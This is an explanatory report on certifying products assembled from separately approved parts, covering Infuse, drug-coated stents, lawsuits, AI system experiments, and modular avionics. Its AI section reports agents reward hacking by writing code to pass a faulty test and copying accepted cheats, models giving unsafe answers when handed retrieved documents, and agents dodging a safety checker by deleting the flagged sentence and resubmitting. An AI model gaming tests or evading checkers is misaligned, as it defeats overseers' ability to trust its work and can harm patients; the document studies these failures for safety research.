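Interactions are easier to foresee when both parts are known to cause the same type of harm. Horvath's example is a pump that delivers a drug through a tube left in the body. Both the tube and the drug can irritate tissue, so a reviewer can expect irritation from the pair, even if it is hard to say how much. A type of harm that neither part is known to cause is harder to anticipate. Horvath gives the example of the antidepressant Paxil and the cholesterol drug Pravachol. Neither seems to raise blood sugar alone, but together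 they do, and researchers discovered this only by searching data after both drugs were on the market.

Horvath suspects that such surprises are more likely when the parts are of different types, because regulators have less experience with those combinations. This is plausible, but he supports it with a few cases rather than a comparison of rates.

The Cypher stent shows the risk of approving parts once and reusing the approval. It combined a stent that the FDA had approved as a device with sirolimus, which the FDA had approved as a drug, and it still caused late clots. The two approvals were useful because nobody had to establish again what sirolimus was. But neither covered sirolimus seeping from a metal stent into an artery wall, and only long follow-up of patients with the finished stent could have revealed the effects.

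### Infuse, a new protein inside a device

People with a worn-out disc in the lower back sometimes have surgery to fuse the vertebrae above and below it. Surgeons used to take bone from the patient's hip and pack it into the gap, which left a second, painful wound. Medtronic's Infuse replaced that bone with a protein, rhBMP-2, that makes the body grow new bone. *A Critical Review of Commercial Collagen-Based Scaffolds in Bone Regeneration* describes how the surgeon removes the disc, soaks a collagen sponge in the protein, packs the sponge into two hollow metal cages, and places the cages between the vertebrae.

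The FDA approved Infuse in July 2002 only for adults with a single worn disc in the lowest part of the back, according to the agency's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002). The approval required surgeons to operate from the front and patients to have had six months of other treatment first.

The FDA reviewed the protein and the cage together through its device route, although no regulator anywhere had approved the protein before. The agency's public notice, *InFUSE™ Bone Graft/LT-CAGE™ Lumbar Tapered Fusion Device*, describes the product as a device that differs from similar ones because it uses a genetically engineered protein. That suggests the FDA saw the protein as an improvement to a familiar kind of device, like the drug on a stent. One could also argue that the cage assists the protein, because the cage keeps the vertebrae apart and holds the protein in place while the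 protein grows the bone that fuses them. The FDA later used similar reasoning to give the drug centre the lead on its hypothetical chemotherapy disc.

The choice affected how much evidence Medtronic needed. New drugs are tested in two or more human trials, which are usually randomised and blinded, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. They typically involve several thousand people and take several years. A high-risk device can be approved on one main trial, and the law requires the FDA to ask for the "least burdensome" evidence that is sufficient. Horvath cites reviews of device approvals in which 73% of the main trials were not randomised and 86% were not blinded.

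For Infuse, Medtronic provided a pilot study of 14 people and a main study of 427. Horvath compares this with the diabetes drug Victoza, which the FDA approved based on five blinded trials with 3,978 patients. He describes the main Infuse study as neither randomised nor blinded. It is doubtful that the study was not randomised, because *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) lists Medtronic's eight main trials of the protein as randomised. Even so, 427 people is very few for a drug that no regulator had approved before.

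Surgeons could also use the protein without the cage. In January 2002, an FDA advisory panel discussed the risk of unapproved use. The Gray Sheet's *Off-Label Concerns With InFuse Raised, But Panel Decides Against Bundling* reports that Medtronic avoided a proposed condition that would have tied the protein to its cage. The company packaged the two separately. *Conflict of Interest in Spine Research Reporting* cites figures showing that US surgeons used the protein in 0.69% of spinal fusions in 2002 and 24.89% by 2006. Nearly 90% of all uses were outside the approval, according to Horvath. So in most patients, surgeons used a combination of protein, hardware and operation that the FDA had not approved.

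### What the trial data showed

In some patients, bone grew where it should not have and pressed on nearby nerves. Horvath lists severe pain, paralysis and incontinence among the reported results. Since the protein's purpose is to grow bone, this looks mostly like an inherited risk, although the dose and where the surgeon put it must also have made a difference. Some patients who later sued said their surgeon had used the protein without any cage.

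In 2011, after a dispute in medical journals, Medtronic agreed to hand over its trial data to a project at Yale University. The project gave the same records, from 17 trials with 2,091 patients, to a team at the University of York and another at Oregon Health & Science University. Neither team knew the other's methods. Both published their results in June 2013, and Low and colleagues later compared them.

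The York team found that the protein raised the rate of successful bone fusion by 14% in relative terms compared with standard grafts. It also found an average improvement of 3.5 points on a 100-point disability scale but called the reduction in pain clinically insignificant. The Oregon team analysed each type of operation separately and found no significant difference in fusion. It concluded that the protein had no proven clinical advantage over a graft of the patient's own bone. The teams' findings differed partly because York pooled all the operations, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

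Cancer was the most alarming possibility. The Oregon team found that patients who received the protein had 3.45 times the risk of cancer after two years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.98 to 6.00. By four years, the team's estimate had fallen to 1.82 and York's was 1.98, neither of them statistically significant. The Oregon team warned that the cancers were of many kinds, which makes a single cause less likely.

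Larger studies since then have been more reassuring about cancer. Becker's Spine Review's *5 key notes on rhBMP for spinal fusion* summarises a study of 16,914 patients in which cancer was almost as common without the protein (9.0 cases per 1,000 person-years) as with it (9.5). Duke Health's *Spinal Fusion Material, BMP, Increases Risk of Benign Tumors, Not Cancer* describes a study that found no increase in cancer but more benign tumours of the brain and nervous system.

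The FDA left Infuse on the market. In December 2015 it approved three more spinal uses, as ODT's *FDA Approves Infuse Bone Graft for Three New Spine Surgery Indications* (2015) reported. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for one extension of the approval, filed under the original device application, covers the protein's use with other cages and with metal screws and rods.

### How the assignment affected lawsuits

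Horvath argues that regulating Infuse as a device deprived patients of two sources of information about it, a thorough review before approval and lawsuits afterwards. In his account, scientists in the mid-twentieth century discovered most drugs in nature and could not predict their effects without giving them to many people. Engineers mostly knew what a device would do because they had designed it. US law therefore came to demand more information about ordinary drugs than about ordinary devices. A new drug faces the FDA's toughest review, and patients can still sue its maker under state law for failing to warn them, while a high-risk device faces a lighter review and courts block most such suits.

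Nobody planned this arrangement, but Horvath thinks it makes sense because the products whose risks are hardest to predict get the most scrutiny. A new drug inside a device can be as unpredictable as any other new drug and can also interact with the device, yet it gets the lighter review and its maker is largely protected from lawsuits.

That protection comes from *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case. A 1976 federal law stops states from setting safety requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the FDA's. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law blocks many state-law claims against the maker of a device with full FDA approval, including claims over its design and labelling. The Court reasoned that if a jury awards damages because a warning was too weak, the state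 is in effect requiring a stronger warning than the FDA did. Patients can still sue when the company has broken the FDA's rules.

A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed failure-to-warn suits against the makers of new drugs. A drug maker can strengthen its warnings without waiting for the FDA's permission, so it can obey both the agency and a jury.

In *Aaron v. Medtronic*, several hundred Infuse patients claimed that excess bone growth had caused chronic pain, sterility and other injuries. In 2016 a federal court in Ohio treated the whole product, including the protein, as a device and dismissed their failure-to-warn claims. The dismissal came before Medtronic would have had to hand over internal documents, so the case could not bring new information to light.

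Horvath found nearly fifty Infuse cases, involving thousands of patients, in which Medtronic used this defence. Most courts agreed with the company, but a few let claims continue because Medtronic had allegedly promoted unapproved uses. The Regulatory Review's *The Problem with Regulating Combination Products* (2020), a summary of Horvath's article, adds that courts dismissed some combination-product claims before they considered whether the product had caused the injury. Those rulings therefore don't show whether the product was safe.

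The makers of drug-coated stents benefited too when a Louisiana judge dismissed a suit over a Taxus stent in 2009. FDAnews' *Drug-Eluting Stents Protected by Preemption, Judge Rules* (2009) quotes a lawyer who called the decision significant because it extended the protection to a combination product whose primary mode of action is that of a device. The FDA had insisted in 2005 that the primary mode of action determines "assignment only", but in these courts it also helped to determine whether an injured patient could sue.

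### Horvath's remedies and their limits

Horvath suggests that the FDA send more combination products to the drug centre when their main action is unclear, and require larger, randomised, blinded trials for those that stay with the device centre. He accepts that companies would challenge the assignments in court, as the maker of the skin wash Diphoterine did successfully. He also accepts that a blinded trial of an implant may involve sham surgery on the comparison group, which many doctors consider unethical, and that some devices have too few users for a large trial.

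For the courts, he recommends the reasoning in *Miller v. Mylan*, a 2014 appeals court case about a skin patch that releases the painkiller fentanyl. A woman died after her patch delivered several times the intended dose. Michigan law protected the makers of FDA-approved drugs from lawsuits over such deaths, and the FDA regulated the patch as a drug. The court still let the suit proceed, because federal law defines the patch as a combination product and Michigan's protection covered only drugs.

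If courts read the 1976 device law the same way, it would not protect the maker of Infuse, because Infuse is legally a combination product, even though the FDA regulates it as a device. But Congress wrote that law 14 years before it created a procedure for combination products, so the wording doesn't settle the question, as Horvath admits. When he wrote in 2019, no court had applied *Miller* to the device law. Even if a court did, a company could still argue that a suit conflicts with the FDA's work in other ways.

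### Would a drug review have found the harm?

Larger, blinded trials would probably have shown much earlier that Infuse had little advantage over a bone graft. It is less certain that they would have exposed the harm, because Medtronic's published trials had enough patients to find common complications and still reported none. Aspenberg (2011), in *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, notes that 13 industry-sponsored trials with 780 patients reported no complications from the protein. If the true rate had been 1%, the chance of seeing none in that many patients would have been about one in 2,500. Later publications suggested a rate between 10% and 50%, according to Horvath.

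Chance cannot explain such a gap. In *A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 trials in spinal surgery*, Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner (2011) compared the journal articles with the FDA's data summaries to find what the articles had left out. Aspenberg concluded that several of the articles were deliberately deceitful. In its 2002 summary, which Horvath quotes, the FDA acknowledged that several kinds of complication were common but said they were about equally common in the comparison group. The agency therefore knew of complications when it approved Infuse, while surgeons read articles that reported none from the protein.

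A drug review would not have prevented misleading articles. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes a review of 11 studies that compared published and unpublished documents. Journal articles alone left out a median of 64% of the adverse events, so the problem extends well beyond Infuse. Drug approval also does not stop doctors from using a product in unapproved ways. Even a perfect trial of Infuse in the lower back would not have tested it in the neck, where swelling can block the airway.

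Biased reporting therefore seems to better explain why so many surgeons adopted Infuse without knowing its dangers. Horvath's explanation better fits the earlier failure, when the FDA approved a new protein without strong evidence that it was worth using. For Taxus, a drug-style programme with several thousand patients might have detected the clots, but only if it had followed the patients for years.

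Losing lawsuits as a source of information probably mattered less than Horvath's main argument implies, and some of the evidence is his own. He checked two famous cases in which people credit lawsuits with exposing a drug's dangers, Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx. In both, researchers had published the evidence before the suits could have uncovered it. The same seems true of Infuse. Carragee and colleagues published their review in 2011, and Medtronic agreed to release its data that August, before the thousands of patient lawsuits filed since 2013. The threat of suits might have made the company more careful from the start, but that is hard to test. The patients in *Aaron* clearly lost the chance of compensation on their failure-to-warn claims.

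### Could the FDA have asked for separate applications?

The FDA could probably have demanded drug-level evidence about the protein and still left the device centre in charge. Horvath points out that senators did not want companies to need a separate approval for every part, so the FDA had a reason to prefer a single application. But the Senate committee behind the 1990 law had also expected full data on each part, and the FDA's regulation has allowed separate applications since at least 2005.

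A separate drug application would have taken longer and cost more, and patients would have waited for a product that spared them a second wound. But the protein was only a little better than a bone graft, so the delay would have done most of them little harm.

Separate approval might not have preserved the patients' right to sue, though. In *Riley v. Cordis*, a man had a heart attack two years after he received a Cypher stent. He argued that with a proper warning his doctors would have kept him on anti-clotting drugs. He also argued that the court should apply drug law to the stent's coating, which contained sirolimus, a separately approved drug. The court refused and treated the stent as "a single medical device".

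An AI regulator could repeat the Infuse problem if a company added a new language model to a familiar ordering system and the regulator let its ordering software team lead the review. That team might ask only for the evidence it usually requires of ordering software. A rule could prevent this by letting the AI model team set the evidence required for the model, whichever team leads. The rule would not catch a fault like the late clots in Taxus. Finding that kind of fault would require testing the assembled system and monitoring it after release.

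## Experiments in which safe AI parts made a less safe system

Doctors needed years of follow-up to discover the late clots in the Taxus stent. AI systems are easier to experiment on, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times with and without another part. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, parts that had behaved safely alone made a less safe system when combined. In others, an extra part made the system safer.

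### Safe models given safe documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether language models are safer when they answer from trusted documents. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Eleven models were given 5,592 harmful questions, such as requests for help with writing malware. Each model answered first from its own knowledge, and again with five paragraphs that a search program had picked from Wikipedia. Another model, trained to recognise unsafe text, judged the answers.

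Eight of the eleven models behaved very differently when given the documents, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The number of harm categories in which it failed rose from seven to all 16.

Unsafe documents explain only a small part of the increase in unsafe answers. An and colleagues had two models check the retrieved documents, and only 5.3% of the document sets contained anything unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5% of the time with an unsafe set and 7.9% of the time with a safe one, but safe sets were so much more common that they accounted for 82% of its unsafe answers. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time without documents and 11.4% of the time with safe ones.

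An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless facts to harmful use, such as by turning an article about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping a pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous information from its own training, although it had been instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught the models to refuse direct questions but had not covered summarising sources, though they did not test this explanation.

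The effect varied a lot between models. The rate of unsafe responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when it was given safe documents. Google's Gemma-7B seemed to get slightly safer, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it was probably just bad at using them. This matters for certification because a part can pass a safety test by being incompetent and then fail when its developer improves it.

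Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found a narrower effect. They chose the documents themselves and gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. All five gave the most harmful answers when a document contained the answer. When the documents covered the topic but not the answer, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer, one was slightly less safe, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Every model was safer with unrelated documents than with none, so longer input alone can't be the cause.

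Combining safe models with safe documents can therefore produce unsafe answers, but whether it does depends on the model and probably on how strictly "safe document" is defined. Some paragraphs that An and colleagues counted as safe may have been more useful to a malicious user than the automated ratings indicated. The models in both studies are also small or now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

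The models already contained the dangerous knowledge, so this is partly an inherited risk. The retrieved documents affected when the models included it in their answers. A reviewer who had tested Llama-3-8B only with direct questions would have had good reason to approve it, but would have been wrong to assume that a product combining it with a search of Wikipedia was also safe.

### Teams that checked less than a single agent

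*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

No program could meet both the safety requirement and the cost limit, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so to be safe enough a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient, which was over the limit.

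In the team, a manager agent divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than five for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A regulator could not have predicted how a team would behave from the model's ability or its results on another task.

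To find out why, the researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the team did all three less often than the single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to four points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

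Several obvious remedies did not work reliably: having agents review each other's modules, telling the reviewers to look for safety problems, opening a group chat, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and put one coder in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any module. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agents' level of safety. On the news task, it closed most of the safety gap for every model but one.

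*Worse Together* (2026) reports a related result from four simulated environments. Giving each user a separate agent often worked worse than having one agent coordinate for everyone, although the size of the difference varied and separate agents sometimes did better. Appointing a team lead could recover the lost performance.

These results suggest that a lead reviewer would need a duty to test the finished product and the power to have any part changed. They don't prove that a lead reviewer would make medical products safer, because hospital committees and regulators are not AI agents. Most of the surveyed US hospitals that used predictive AI held several bodies accountable for it. That resembles making every coder responsible, which did not reliably help.

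The sepsis experiment also has a built-in conflict between safety and cost. A team was "less safe" if its program saved money in ways that were worse for patients, and a task without that conflict might produce a smaller gap. All the models were Anthropic's.

### Cheating that spread through a shared record

The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* mostly failed to notice or fix a problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that broke an explicit rule. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

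When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An ordinary program assigned the "accepted" label to any code that passed the visible tests. The system therefore combined a model that rarely cheated alone with a program that applied its rule correctly to a faulty test. Describing the rule was enough to cause some cheating. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. In a comparison group that was not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

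Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so it would have seemed almost perfect if tested alone. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where the next agent could see how to cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. Deleting rejected work might prevent this, though Vaid did not test it.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also did not always persist. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cheating would start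 in a real product.

Most of these teams were copies of one model, which share the same weaknesses and affect each other mainly through what they write. The rates from these teams cannot be applied to a medication assistant, because its dose rule doesn't copy the output of other parts. The retrieval studies combined different kinds of parts, but they measured answers to malicious questions, not mistakes in ordinary work. None of these researchers took separately approved parts from different suppliers, predicted the error rate of the combination, and then measured it. Component-level certification would need that kind of evidence.

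### Rules and checkers that made agents safer

The study most relevant to the medication assistant comes from a hospital in Berlin. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) built a simulated records system and had six AI agents write summaries, prepare cancer meetings and update follow-up plans. They used 48 invented cases and made a second version of 43 of them with a misleading document, such as a letter that gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

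Every agent worked on every version under three arrangements. In the first, the system checked only basic matters such as the agent's permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules, such as requiring a cited report to exist and be current. The third also had a separate language model check each action before it took effect. If the rules or the checker blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could try again.

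| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 19.4% |
| Basic checks and rules | 16.7% |
| Basic checks, rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% |

Together, the rules and the checker prevented about a third of the serious errors, and the agents completed about as many tasks correctly as before. The evidence for the rules alone is weaker, because the confidence interval for their effect included zero. The study was also too small to show a clear benefit for any single agent, so the result depends on averaging all six.

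The safeguards were much less precise than one would expect from those figures. With both in place, only 191 of 595 blocks stopped a real mistake. The agents could revise their work in seconds, but a doctor would tire of two false alarms for every useful one. In about a quarter of the runs with at least one justified block, a serious error still remained, sometimes because the agent removed the sentence that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

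Other researchers have also found benefits from mixing different kinds of parts. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that fixed rules can eliminate a large class of violations by AI agents without making them less useful, but that some requirements still need a model's judgement. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists and a language model looked for 91 planted prescribing errors. For errors that could cause serious harm, a pharmacist using the model was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone.

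A part can also improve its own step but have little effect on the final result. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model and rules to plan treatment from clinical guidelines. When its developers removed the rule-based calculator for cancer staging, the share of exactly correct stages fell by 18.8 percentage points, but agreement with the correct final result fell by only 1.3 points, perhaps because neighbouring stages often lead to the same treatment. Scoring the calculator alone would therefore greatly overstate its effect on patients.

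### How a shared record defeats a checker

The Berlin safeguards did worst when the documents were misleading. Even with the rules and the checker, 17.4% of those runs ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened the misleading document, and 58% of the false statements they wrote in those cases cited it as a source. The checker could read the same documents. The researchers tried a larger model as the checker for two of the agents, but it did not reduce errors further. That fits their view that the remaining errors came from false information that looked well supported.

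A simple calculation shows how much a shared source can matter. Suppose the medication assistant's language model drafts a wrong order in 5% of cases, and the vendor of the rule engine has shown that it catches 90% of wrong orders. One would expect 10% of the errors to get through:

5% × 0.10 = 0.5%

Now suppose half of the errors happen because the patient's record is wrong. It might contain an old blood test that shows healthy kidneys. The model proposes a normal dose, and the rule engine reads the same blood test and approves it. The rule engine catches none of these errors but still catches 90% of the others. In 100,000 orders, this gives:

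| Cause of the error | Wrong drafts | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Anything else | 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,250 | 2,750 |

The final error rate is 2.75%, which is 5.5 times the expected rate. The rule engine now catches 45% of errors instead of 90%, although nobody has changed it and every rule works as written.

Real systems do read outdated records. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, describe a tool that checks prescriptions for blood thinners in South Korean hospitals. Its rule engine and machine-learning model both use the hospital's electronic records. In a pilot, 84 of its 667 alerts were technically wrong, partly because the tool retrieved outdated laboratory results. After the team revised nine rules and added six, all 88 alerts in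 the next check were technically correct. Language models may not notice such problems. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites work in which six models made 1.2 million calls to health-record tools and often failed to detect that a patient's identity did not match.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Two parts can also fail together because they have similar weaknesses, even if neither has read a false record. This is a particular concern when one language model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate at which both fail is:

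*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the expected rate if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra risk from making the same mistakes. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both fail on 0.5% of false claims. If the better model failed only when the other did, both would fail on 5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers. With that correlation, the formula gives 2.1%, about four times the rate for independent models.

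Buying the checker from another company may not help much. In one of the group's comparisons, pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of measurement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

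### What a regulator would have to test

Testing the assembled medication assistant might not reveal the shared record. If the regulator used only correct records, errors caused by wrong records would not occur. The model would draft a wrong order in about 2.5% of cases, the rule engine would catch 90% of those, and the test would show a final error rate of 0.25%. That is half the expected rate, so the assistant would look better than its vendors had promised.

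Using real records would not be enough either. If the people marking the results relied on the same records, they would see a normal dose next to a healthy blood test and call it correct, so they too would count only 0.25%. They would need to compare the orders with something outside the record, such as the laboratory's latest result or a new blood test. Among 1,000 real orders, they would then find about 27 errors instead of the expected five.

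A regulator could also put wrong values into copies of patient records and track the results. If the wrong values led to 100 harmful drafts, a rule engine with its own reliable source of data would block about 90, while one that read the same wrong values would block none. This test would need fewer orders than random sampling, but to calculate the final error rate, the regulator would have to estimate separately how common wrong records are.

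The integrator could fix much of the problem by having the rule engine get blood test results directly from the laboratory, or reject any that are too old. To require this, a regulator would have to know where each part gets its information.

### The cascade proposal

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators should study this flow of information directly. They use "cascade" to describe how each part's output changes what later parts do, so effects can build up or cancel out along the supply chain.

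Their example is an invented mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. That result brings in a crisis plan, which a language model uses to write a response. As a result, a passing complaint about stress becomes a formal report to the employer. Each part might still pass its own test, because the database found relevant messages and the model followed the plan it received.

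According to Neumann and Singh, audits of a model usually test it alone or change one part at a time. Audits of a finished application can show that the chatbot files too many reports, but often not which step caused the problem. They propose an audit that would trace data through the connections between parts, try different configurations, and check whether safety features still work after other parts have changed the input. It would also record which company controls each part and what that company can see, because the integrator may be unable to inspect the outside service that declared the crisis.

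For the medication assistant, tracing the data would quickly show that the model and the rule engine read the same blood test. To learn whether this caused a few extra errors or thousands, the regulator would still need to plant false values or check real orders. Neumann and Singh propose a subject for research more than a finished method. They report no experiments and don't say who could force several suppliers to open their systems to an auditor. Tracing is also harder when an agent chooses its own tools, since its next request may take a route the auditor has never seen.

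## Approving parts in advance: modular avionics and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners contain computers, sensors and software from many suppliers, and aviation regulators have long let suppliers prove that some of these parts are sound before installation. The supplier earns "credit", which spares later users some of the testing and paperwork. The company seeking approval for the aircraft must still show that the whole aircraft is safe.

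The oldest form of credit is the technical standard order, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets a minimum performance standard for one type of equipment, such as an autopilot or a cockpit display. A supplier that meets the standard receives an authorisation for the equipment, but this does not permit its installation in an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has equivalent orders. According to EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), an authorisation does not by itself show that a part is technically suitable for the system it will join.

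### Reusable software, step by step

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) introduced the first procedure for software suppliers to carry accepted evidence from one company's project to another's. Before then, a supplier could resubmit everything for each aircraft, or trace its evidence back to an old approval and argue that it still applied. The procedure is voluntary and suits general-purpose software, such as operating systems and communication protocols.

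The supplier begins with the objectives in DO-178B, the industry standard for airborne software at the time. For each objective, it claims full, partial or no credit and lists its evidence, its assumptions and the work left for the integrator. If any work remains, the supplier can claim only partial credit, however well it explains that work.

The supplier must also describe the software's intended use, limits and failure modes, and the effect of every setting a user can change. It must disclose known faults it has not fixed and analyse their possible effects. It can keep its source code from the integrator, for example by depositing it with a third party, but the FAA must be able to inspect everything. Like the FDA's master files, this arrangement lets a regulator check evidence that the customer never sees.

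The integrator then has to:

- confirm that each of the supplier's assumptions holds in the new system;
- complete the objectives for which the supplier earned partial or no credit;
- test the software on the actual computer, including its timing and use of memory;
- analyse how data and commands pass between the new part and the others;
- work out whether any of the known faults matter in this aircraft.

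The FAA issues an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the software. If a later integrator uses the same version within the same limits, and no new concerns arise, the FAA does not need to review the supplier's data again. But the letter must state that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

These steps could have caught the dose-field fault in the medication assistant. They would have required the rule vendor to write down that "dose" means the daily total, and the integrator to check what its own code put in that field.

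Any change to the software invalidates the letter. The supplier or integrator must trace which requirements, code and tests the change affects, repeat the relevant tests, and seek a new acceptance as part of another project. An integrator that changes the software without the supplier's help becomes responsible for all the evidence. Suppliers also keep a list of every customer so that they can warn the others about a fault in one aircraft.

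### Several functions on one computer

Older aircraft usually had a separate box for each electronic function. Integrated modular avionics runs several functions on shared computers, so one fault can disable more than one of them. The industry standard DO-297 therefore divides acceptance into stages, which the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) adopts:

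1. **The module**, such as a computer with its operating system.
2. **The application** that runs on it, such as flight-control software.
3. **The assembled system** of modules and applications.
4. **The installation** in the aircraft.

The FAA accepts each stage only after accepting the earlier stages on which that stage depends. It issues reusable letters for modules and applications but never for the assembled system or its installation.

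This approach depends on "robust partitioning", in which the shared computer gives each application its own memory and processing time and prevents a faulty application from taking another's. If the partitioning works, an engineer can add a new application without invalidating the tests of the existing ones. The module's supplier also defines a "usage domain", which EASA describes as an exhaustive list of the conditions that users must respect. The integrator checks that all the applications together stay within it.

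Partitioning does not stop an application from sending false information through a connection it is allowed to use. A medication assistant's language model and rule engine could run on separate computers and still both act on the same outdated blood test.

The FAA and EASA disagree about how much to approve in advance. EASA recognises the European version of DO-297 but rejects acceptance letters for software parts. It gives formal credit only through its technical standard orders, which for modular avionics cover either a module or an application already integrated with a module. Companies can still reuse old evidence in Europe, but they take full responsibility for it and must agree with EASA on how much checking they can skip.

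### What advance approval saves

Suppose that reviewing a rule engine thoroughly takes 100 days and checking it inside one product takes 30. Ten integrators working separately would spend 1,300 days. If the vendor instead spent 150 days preparing evidence that all of them could use, and each integrator still did its own 30-day check, the total would be 450 days. With one customer, this approach would take 180 days instead of 130, but with two it would already save time.

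These numbers are invented, but the FAA also expects the first project to cost more and later ones less. David Hempe, the manager of its aircraft engineering division, called the scheme a "win/win" for government and industry, but Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were weighing the cost of adopting it against uncertain benefits.

The access to evidence that advance approval provides may matter more than the time it saves. A start-up that builds a medication assistant on an LLM cannot inspect how the developer trained and tested the model, and would struggle to repeat the work. An approval scheme gives the developer a reason to prepare that evidence once and show it to a regulator. A part used by many customers also builds up a longer safety record than it would with any one of them.

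### A function that grew after its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of a manufacturer relying on earlier work without checking it again. Boeing based MCAS, a flight-control function, on a design from another aircraft and reused assumptions and safety analyses from older models. MCAS did not have a reusable-software letter or its own technical standard order, so the crashes were not failures of those schemes.

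The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in March 2017 as a change to the existing design. The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured too steep an angle.

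On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The left sensor showed an angle about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the stabiliser automatically pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the final few. On the previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely.

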